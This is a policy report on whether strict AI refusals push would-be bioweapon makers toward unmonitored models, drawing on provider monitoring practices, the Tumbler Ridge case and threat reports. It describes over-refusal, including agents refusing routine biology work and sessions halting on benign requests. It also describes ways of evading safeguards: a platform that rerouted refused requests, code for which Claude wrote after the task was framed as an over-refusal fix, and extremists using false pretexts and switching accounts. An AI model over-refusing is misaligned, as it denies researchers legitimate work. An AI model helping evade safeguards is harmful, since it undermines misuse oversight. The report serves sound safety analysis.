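# Do strict AI refusals drive would-be bioweapon makers to models nobody monitors?

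## Why might strict refusals make dangerous users harder to see?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a great deal of biology, a small part of which would help someone build a weapon. The companies that run these models train them to refuse dangerous requests. Many also check what users ask and sometimes report a user to the police. According to the displacement argument, these two precautions conflict because strict refusals push dangerous people towards unmonitored models, where no company can notice or report them. Critics answer that the important thing is to withhold the help, whatever the person does afterwards.

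Suppose two people ask a commercial chatbot for the same help with a biological weapon, and it refuses them both. One rewords the question and tries again the next evening. The other downloads a free model to a home computer and asks there. The first person has no answer so far, and the company has a record of every attempt. The second may have an answer, perhaps a bad one, and no company knows about the questions asked at home.

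The chatbot in this story is a hosted model, which means it runs on the servers of a company, the provider, and people reach it over the internet. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy essay on biological risk, treats this as a critical advantage because the provider controls the interface that every query passes through, and so can log queries and flag suspicious patterns.

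A refusal can come from the model itself, if its developer trained it to decline, or from a safety classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system in which a biology request to Fable 5 that a classifier flags goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It is milder than a refusal and probably gives the user less reason to leave.

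A user who leaves after a refusal can turn to an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. When it runs on the user's own or rented hardware, it is called a local model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of open-weight text models altered to disable safeguards in the thousands.

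*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a test in which the group Tech Against Terrorism put requests for terrorist help to 27 models. Two safety-stripped models, meaning models altered so that they no longer refuse, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals.

Hosted models are not always monitored. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) points out that some companies host uncensored models online and advertise that they keep no logs. The relevant category is therefore unmonitored models, meaning any model, local or hosted, whose use nobody watches in order to stop or report misuse.

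Uplift is the extra chance of success that a model gives someone over what they could do without it, so a model that answers with confident nonsense gives none. Misuse visibility is what a provider can learn about dangerous users from their requests. According to the displacement argument, a provider that refuses strictly gives less uplift but also loses misuse visibility.

### The five premises

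In this report, a weapons seeker is a person or group trying to obtain a biological, toxin or chemical weapon. Strict refusals would make weapons seekers harder to see only if five things are true.

1. Strict refusals make weapons seekers leave hosted models.
2. They find an unmonitored model good enough for their purpose.
3. Had they stayed, the provider would have noticed them.
4. Someone would have acted on what the provider noticed.
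5. Nothing else would reveal them.

Premise 1 is easy to accept too quickly because it assumes that refusals cause weapons seekers to move to unmonitored models. Someone who goes straight to a local model without trying a hosted one is unmonitored, but not because of a refusal. A cautious person may leave a hosted model because the provider keeps records, in which case gentler refusals would not keep him there. Others may give up. There is also little evidence on what people do with altered models, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) calls it anecdotal.

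Premise 2 depends on how far unmonitored models trail the best hosted ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, puts the gap at around four months in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. But the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

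On premise 3, a provider that can see a request may still not recognise it as dangerous. Tse and colleagues credit providers with real control but say they have a narrow view of how people use their models. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This creates a tension in the argument, because the people a provider would notice most easily, the clumsy ones who ask outright, are probably also the least able to get much out of a substitute. A skilled weapons seeker may do well with a local model, but he might have escaped notice on the hosted one too.

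Premise 4 concerns institutions, and a case with no AI model in it shows how that link can break. The Counterfactual recounts that in January 2026, Las Vegas police and the FBI raided a house containing laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. The house was linked to a person who had run an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, which investigators found three years earlier. The authorities had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023, but they raided the house only after a separate tip.

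That tip also bears on premise 5, since people who never use a hosted model can reveal themselves in other ways. A weapons seeker has to obtain physical materials and equipment. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for monitoring those steps, especially DNA orders, because the checks should work about equally well whether the model is open or closed. People also talk about their plans. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. That claim reached the public through the Counter Extremism Project, without a model provider having to detect anything.

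Each of the five premises assumes that the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. Using made-up numbers, if each held in four cases out of five, about a third of weapons seekers would escape detection because of strict refusals (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each held in half the cases, the share would be about 3 percent (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The argument weakens quickly when several premises are merely plausible, but even 3 percent could matter a great deal when the harm is a pandemic.

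### Who makes the argument

Kindo's *AI Model Censorship Impact on Cybersecurity* (2025) makes nearly the whole argument as it applies to cybercrime. Kindo writes that strict censorship "pushes attackers toward other resources, which security teams have even less visibility into," and would rather see criminals try a mainstream model, where some oversight is possible. The company sells a platform for running AI models, including uncensored ones, in security work, so it has a clear commercial interest in this conclusion. As evidence, it cites the appearance of FraudGPT and WormGPT, which sellers marketed to criminals as free of restrictions, but it gives no figures for how many people moved to them after a refusal. It also concedes that refusals can thwart amateurs, so premise 1 doesn't apply to a good many people.

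Writers on biosecurity seem to rarely state the argument as fully for biological weapons. They mostly assert one or two of its steps and use them for a different purpose.

The link these sources assert most often is the loss of visibility. Bengio and colleagues say only that monitoring the use of open-weight models "is more difficult" than monitoring closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse". Tse and colleagues go furthest. Their framework, produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, lists "Loss of visibility for developers" as its first misuse risk. They write that once the weights are out, a developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The claim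 has some credibility because Z.AI is describing its own business.

All these passages are about publishing weights. Tse and colleagues recommend more conservative safety thresholds before an open release. *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes a stripped local model as "unobserved in a way no commercial assistant can be", ends by calling for refusals that nobody can remove from an open model. The Counterfactual recommends that the United States consider what it could do about Chinese open-weight models if it judged their risk unacceptable. One can accept all of this and still want hosted models to refuse as strictly as they do now.

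In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) comes closer to the displacement argument, arguing that restrictions on open-weight models "may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk" because demand moves to informal channels and to foreign providers with less oversight. But Gomes is writing about countries and organisations that need AI for ordinary purposes and lose access to it. Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and building oversight into the hardware that runs them. Gomes also considers a milder restriction that offers people monitored cloud services instead, and accepts that even then some displacement would persist among actors who specifically want to evade oversight, as weapons seekers do.

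Scientists who complain about over-refusal also point to the availability of other models. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist remarks in passing that Chinese models make AI regulation pointless beyond "delaying access to frontier capabilities for under a year". 0dev's *OpenAI shuts down protein design project, driving researcher to open-weight models* describes a researcher who did switch, but an unsigned summary of one case is weak evidence. SecureBio argues more carefully than the biologist that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable and permissive open-weight models are free to download.

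That last claim is about futility, which people easily confuse with displacement. If refusals are merely futile, a provider might as well keep them. The displacement argument is that refusals do harm, which can be true only if the provider had a real chance of catching the person who left.

### The case for refusing anyway

The opposing view is that refusing help prevents harm wherever the user goes next, because people seeking weapons get worse help if they switch to a worse model, and some never switch.

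Anthropic made a version of this argument about Fable 5. Its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else." If that is right, premise 2 fails for as long as Fable 5 keeps its lead, because users who leave have no equally capable model to switch to. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted that this would hurt many harmless users. People who doubt the value of such blocks tend to reply that the lead is short. Much of the disagreement is then about how valuable a few months' delay is, and whether the next model opens a new lead before the old one closes.

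In the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the author guesses that releasing the weights of models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where no such weights are public and hosted models have high-quality safeguards. The author calls this estimate very uncertain, and it comes mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. It also assumes that safeguards on hosted models can remove most of the risk, which the displacement argument disputes. The author would still not campaign against such releases, because of other dangers from AI. The essay recommends strong safeguards for hosted models and much better screening of DNA orders.

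Someone could accept all five premises and still side with Anthropic. A provider that refuses less so that it can keep monitoring weapons seekers has to give them some help, and that help might be what they lacked.

### Strict refusal and broad refusal

Much of the debate confuses strict refusal of clearly dangerous requests with broad refusal that also blocks ordinary biology questions. SecureBio's benchmark, BioTIER, separates the two. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 249 of these for all users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and models should answer those only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are borderline, and models should always answer them.

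Across 52 models, refusal rates for dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Every open-weight model refused less than half. Nearly all the models answered almost all of the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75 percent. The more cautious models answered somewhat fewer, mostly because of prompts near the boundary. But when Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, its refusals of dangerous and dual-use prompts rose by almost 30 percent and it answered as many harmless ones as before, which suggests that a provider can make a model stricter without making it refuse more harmless requests.

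Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on BioSecBench-Refusal, which contains 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional projects that conceal a biosecurity hazard. The 16 set-ups they tried refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine work and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous work. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from providers' filters, which acted before the model had reasoned about the task. These results are less reassuring than BioTIER's, probably because BioTIER poses questions, while BioSecBench-Refusal sets whole research tasks and hides the danger inside them.

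The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports interviews suggesting that safeguards often restrict benevolent use. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a scientist who wants to design a Lassa fever vaccine asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also block research meant to prevent disease.

Broad refusals may well drive people with ordinary biology questions to open-weight models. Almost none of them are seeking weapons, so their leaving doesn't directly hide anyone dangerous, but it could make dangerous users harder to pick out. If ordinary biologists all run local models, running one is no longer a warning sign. A classifier that flags homework questions also buries any real warnings among false alarms. Both effects are conjecture, and neither is a reason to answer clearly dangerous requests.

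Anthropic has loosened its blocks on everyday biology questions but not on specialist work. In August 2026 it retrained the Fable 5 classifiers and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Before the change, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026), some sessions had stopped mid-task over benign requests. Anthropic promises professionals in the blocked fields trusted access, meaning schemes that open restricted capabilities to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI already runs one for biology. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan says they can't use the scheme because it requires an institutional account and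 their university has none.

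## What does a provider see, and when does it report a user?

Premises 3 and 4 depend on whether the provider would have noticed a weapons seeker who stayed, and whether anyone at the company would then have acted. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published part of their procedure. In one well-documented case, a provider noticed a dangerous user, decided not to tell the police, and later had to explain why.

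### A flagged request, step by step

When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude for help with something that could lead to a biological weapon, software reads the request before any person does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, describes safety classifiers that block information needed to make such a weapon in real time. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes OpenAI's automated monitoring as of July 2025, in which one stage picks out conversations about biology and another judges whether the answers go beyond what OpenAI allows. OpenAI sorts the content by colour. Red covers direct requests for weapons help that have no legitimate purpose, which OpenAI blocks. Yellow covers information that could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, and it usually gets a general answer. Green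 covers basic science.

The user gets a refusal, a vague answer, a full answer or, with Fable 5, an answer from a weaker model. The displacement argument often overlooks that a provider still sees the requests it refuses, because its classifier has to read a request to block it. Blocking a request also doesn't stop the provider from keeping it. If the refusal makes the user leave, the provider loses whatever the user would have asked next.

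Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months, to get through a biological weapons project, and Teran reports that OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. If so, a provider would have many chances to notice a pattern in a weapons seeker who stays, but would see only one odd question from someone who leaves after the first refusal. Anthropic admits that it could be wrong, since someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and never come back.

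But a refusal can also produce evidence. Someone who asks a borderline question and gets an answer looks like any student who asked the same thing, but trying five rewordings after a refusal looks rather different, and the provider would not have seen those rewordings if it had answered. Whether strict refusals make misuse harder for providers to see overall therefore depends on how many people leave and how many keep trying.

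Under the consumer policy in *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Because the longer retention applies to flagged chats, a reviewer may have those but not the ordinary conversations that would put them in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company enforces its rules on violence, gives no retention period.

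At OpenAI, trained staff then look at the flagged conversation, what surrounds it, and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for closer review. This step is needed because false flags can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a million people ask borderline biology questions, ten of them are seeking weapons, and the classifier catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everybody else. Reviewers would then receive nine real cases and about 10,000 false ones, or roughly one real case in every 1,100 flags. They would tell them apart by looking at the whole account, which works only if it contains enough activity to judge.

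In 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, which it calls offline monitoring, to find the jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that people were using in practice. By February 2026 it had cut back on this because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize." That is discouraging, because keeping weapons seekers on a hosted model is valuable only if somebody studies what they do there. The evidence is limited, since offline monitoring was meant to find jailbreaks rather than dangerous people, and Anthropic redacted parts of the chapter that reports this for public safety.

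If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end there. A provider loses sight of a banned user much more completely than a refused one, who can still ask another question. Anyone who wants providers to refuse less so that dangerous people stay in view should probably object to bans first.

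OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, among its collaborations, but its account of how it enforces its rules includes no step for telling other providers about banned users. Someone whom OpenAI bans can presumably open an account elsewhere, where reviewers would have no record of their earlier activity. Information about a user can therefore be lost even when they move from one monitored model to another.

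The last step is referral to the police, which OpenAI makes when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

### Hosted models that nobody watches

All of this applies only when the provider runs the model itself, keeps records and can tell users apart. A lot of hosted use doesn't meet all three conditions.

Some customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. Anthropic normally deletes developers' requests and answers within 30 days, but it can agree to retain no data, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* A real-time classifier can still block a request under such a contract because it doesn't need storage, but there would be no record for a person to review afterwards. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep data for longer to enforce its usage policy, and its published terms don't make clear whether that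 overrides a zero-retention agreement. These agreements are with organisations, so a lone weapons seeker is unlikely to have one, although he might work somewhere that does.

Many people reach a model through a reseller, either a cloud platform or a company that built an app on top of the model. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud to check that its classifiers block the same content on all three, so the refusals carry over. But the provider may see only the reseller's account, in which case one person's questions over several weeks are mixed in with everyone else's, unless the reseller labels its users or monitors them itself. Refusing these users less often would give the provider hardly any extra visibility, since it couldn't follow them individually.

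Other services are private by design. Some encrypt chats so that their own staff can't read them, which rules out human review. Those that keep no logs can at most block a request as it arrives, and the uncensored hosts that advertise having no logs don't even do that.

That leaves companies that host open-weight models developed by somebody else. The developer sees nothing of this use. The host can in principle see everything that OpenAI sees of ChatGPT use, but only if it chooses to look, and there is little public evidence about how many hosts do. This gap matters because premise 2 assumes that refused users end up somewhere unmonitored. If the larger hosts ran classifiers and reviewed the results, they could still see a good share of the displaced users who lack powerful computers of their own.

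Among these arrangements, the published evidence of monitoring is clearest for Anthropic's own service, the two clouds, and the vetted customers it exempts from the blocks. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own service and both clouds, and it says it still monitors the exempt customers' use.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for what a later lawsuit described as "gun violence activity and planning," according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*. The user had spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the posts and some saw warning signs, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI closed the account and didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed two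 family members at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister that month. A person had reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it. O'Leary wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

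Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

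Whoever is right, premise 3 held in this case and premise 4 failed. The classifier worked and a person read the chats, but the company did not pass the warning on. The ban then had the effect that critics fear from refusals, as the user carried on unnoticed, still on ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts some months earlier, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. Under the new rules, it would have referred the June 2025 account. The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. OpenAI went further in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able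 to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending chats seems likely to reduce how much misuse OpenAI can see, though the company will presumably keep the chats it ends.

OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have risen sharply. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that some staff pushed for more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives the total for that quarter alone. At that pace OpenAI would make over 800 referrals in a year, more than 25 times the top of the old range. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count the same things.

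It is also unclear what the 200 referrals were about. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI linked to two examples, a cyberstalking case in Florida and the case of a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI usually sends only the user's messages, police investigating a biology case would learn what the user wanted but not how much help he got. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but hasn't promised to include a breakdown of referrals.

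So nobody outside the company can say how many referrals concerned biology, if any did. There is some reason to expect few, because the test is about imminent harm, which fits a person who says he'll shoot someone this month. A weapons seeker may be a year away from having anything to use, and for most of that year his questions will be about technique rather than a victim. The relaxed criteria make a referral more likely, since he need not name a target. But Teran says only that OpenAI may contact the police "in extreme cases," and the biological safeguards that Anthropic lists in its *Risk Report* include no rule for contacting them. Premise 4 is probably weaker for biology than the figure of 200 makes it look.

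### What the law requires

US law requires providers to report very little. The Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, points out that the Act sets no specific safety standard, so each company decides for itself when to report a user. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

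American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A similar duty for weapons requests would surely raise the number of referrals, but it might not raise the number of useful ones. Providers can match an abusive image against a list of known images, but nobody has a list of questions that only a weapons seeker would ask. A company that faced a penalty for missing a weapons seeker would be tempted to report graduate students with innocent questions.

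The police can also ask the provider for a user's data. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests. In the previous half-year, according to the company's report on government requests, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. A stored record can therefore matter even if the provider never volunteers it. But the police must already suspect someone, so these requests help them build a case much more than find a new weapons seeker.

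Canada may go further with Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, which would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly and require protocols for crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI governance group, said the bill's effect would depend on how the details are worked out. In September, after new reports about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*, 2026).

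Courts could also create a duty to report. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge families, who are suing OpenAI for failing to notify the police, are in effect asking for a similar duty. Even if they win, a rule that depends on an identifiable victim wouldn't obviously cover someone who is learning to grow a pathogen.

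### The privacy objection

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collects objections to OpenAI's disclosure in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. Armed officers can make a mental-health crisis worse. A malicious person could pose as someone else and type threats to get the police to raid that person's home. A public defender worried about lawyers, who have to write about crimes for work. Others expected the monitoring to spread under government pressure, as earlier internet surveillance had. Altman had recently said that conversations with ChatGPT deserve the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist or a lawyer.

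OpenAI replies that the intrusion is narrow. It says its reviewers assess flagged activity, with limited access to user information and under confidentiality rules. Most enforcement stays between the company and the user, and OpenAI tells the police only about imminent and credible threats. This is a fair answer to the complaint that OpenAI's staff read everybody's chats, but a weaker answer to critics' worry that reporting would expand, because it did. Within about a year, OpenAI had loosened its criteria and was making more referrals in a quarter than it used to make in several years. The pressure came mostly from a massacre that an earlier referral might have prevented, which makes the expansion easier to defend.

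In biology, the loss of privacy falls mainly on people who work in the field. Anthropic describes its refusal lines on these topics as "quite broad," and it can keep flagged chats for two years. A virologist can reasonably resent that. Narrower classifiers, like the retrained ones for Fable 5, should reduce the number of innocent people whose chats are kept.

APPSO also objects that people who know a chatbot may report them will censor themselves, so those who most need someone to notice them become harder to notice. Therapists made the same complaint about *Tarasoff*. This is the displacement argument applied to monitoring instead of refusal, and it's awkward for anyone who wants providers to refuse less and monitor more.

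## Do refused users move to other models?

Users may leave a hosted model because it won't answer them or because they fear the provider will pass on its records of their chats. The displacement argument tends to conflate these two reasons. Refusing less weakens only the first, and a provider may lose more of the users who mind being watched each time one of its referrals makes the news.

Suppose 100 weapons seekers all start on the same hosted model. Of these, 40 would leave if it refused them, 50 would leave if they thought the company was watching, and 30 are in both groups. A provider that refuses strictly and also watches loses 60 people (40 + 50 − 30) and keeps 40 in view. If it stops refusing but keeps watching, it loses 50 and keeps 50. It can then watch ten more people, but it has to help all 50 who stay. These numbers are made up, but whatever the real ones are, the provider gains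 only people who would leave over a refusal but put up with surveillance. Probably few careful people would do that, since they have reason to avoid both.

The effects of refusals and monitoring are also hard to separate in practice, because a user who gets a refusal learns that something has read the request. People choose models for other reasons too, such as price, quality, habit and whether the company serves their country.

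### The virology platform

The best-documented example of refusals pushing biology users to other models comes from a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. The report describes five cases of biological research that worried the company, without naming the countries or institutions. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't accuse them of intending harm, so none of them is known to be seeking weapons.

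In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application.

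It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's operator disguised where the traffic came from and used a service that stored no content. The operator said its academic customers were sensitive to Claude's blocks, so it built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and notified government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. The platform then sent its biology requests to more permissive models, and a pre-release test failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the operator described the job as a fix for over-refusal.

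Refusals clearly pushed requests to another model in this case, but the scientists kept using Claude for other things, including editing papers from the chikungunya project. The operator had chosen to switch models, and the scientists may not have known which one was answering. Anthropic inferred from the papers that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. It could still see that the project existed, though it no longer saw the most revealing questions.

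Anthropic probably would not have seen more if Claude had been more lenient, because the sensitive requests would have gone through a service that kept no content, leaving reviewers little to read. The investigation also started from a refusal. Anthropic writes that the grant request would normally have passed through the platform, so the company seems to have seen it partly because somebody took a different route. The case shows that a lone weapons seeker could reach a zero-retention service through a middleman.

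The diverted requests went to other companies' models, and those companies may or may not have monitored for misuse. Some requests to foreign models may also reach an American provider. In the same threat report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, and says DeepSeek did something similar. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records of a man he was tracking, believing he was using Kimi. Anthropic is accusing competitors, but if it is right, an American company can sometimes still see the requests of users who move to a foreign hosted model, though not of those who run a model locally.

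### The influenza researcher who stayed

In Anthropic's other case of refusals pushing a user to a different model, the user ended up on a weaker version of Claude. Also in May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, all with Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block this kind of work. It estimates that the help was mostly clerical assistance with data analysis, study design and ideas, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

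So the refusals moved this researcher to a weaker Anthropic model, where the company could still read the conversations. That is close to what people who worry about displacement want, and Anthropic got it without loosening the classifiers on its best models. However, Anthropic doesn't describe the researcher trying and failing to use a stronger model, so price or habit may have played some part. This also works only while the weakest models stay weak. Each new generation of cheap models will be more useful to a virologist than the last, and at some point the classifiers would have to cover those too.

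The researcher also hid the connection's origin and signed up with an anonymous email address. Anthropic doesn't serve the researcher's region, so an honest account was never possible, and these steps don't necessarily show fear of surveillance. Whatever the motive, the researcher hid on the hosted model instead of leaving it. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people behind them also had to get around a ban to use Claude, and they evidently thought it worth the trouble.

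In the three other cases the classifiers blocked little or nothing, so there was hardly any refusal to push anyone away.

### What Boko Haram did when chatbots refused

The platform's customers were scientists. The best evidence on people who openly intend violence comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. Her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* (July 2026), is based on 57 interviews with 27 people.

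They told her that both main factions used AI to improve explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists the tools as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Each faction had a dedicated AI unit, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to pass their questions up to the units.

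Refusals led these users to switch accounts or chatbots, but neither refusals nor surveillance seems to have driven them off commercial services. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that members considered the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive." When a chatbot refused, trained members gave a false reason for asking, sought help from trainers linked to Islamic State, or tried another account or another company's chatbot. According to HSToday, they also changed accounts when one became risky to use, so surveillance caused some of the switching too. They probably stayed on commercial services largely for convenience, since Islamic State had given them laptops, subscriptions and lessons for these tools.

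That is evidence against premise 1. Juelich interviewed former members of an armed group about what they had used, so unlike anything a provider can publish, her interviews could have revealed the use of local models if the units had relied on them.

But the evidence is old for this field. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, when open-weight models were weaker, and Juelich doesn't assess whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards. More importantly, Boko Haram's members may have stayed because they could talk their way round the refusals. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would respond to strict ones. Another limitation is that the group used AI for conventional weapons. Some former members said it had considered mass-casualty weapons, but according to ADF Magazine neither faction has acquired biological or chemical ones.

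A group that spreads its questions over six commercial services is harder to detect, even if it never leaves those services. Each company has only some of the questions and perhaps a suspended account under a false name. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that relevant information is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. Juelich told the same outlet that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if others don't care, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one." She sees the movement between chatbots as a reason to bring lax companies up to standard, whereas someone making the displacement argument would see it as a reason for strict companies to relax.

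Other supporters of extremist groups also seem to favour the well-known services. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein saw supporters trading prompts in messaging channels and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The most careful supporters presumably don't discuss this in channels that researchers can read.

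### Islamic State's advice on chatbots

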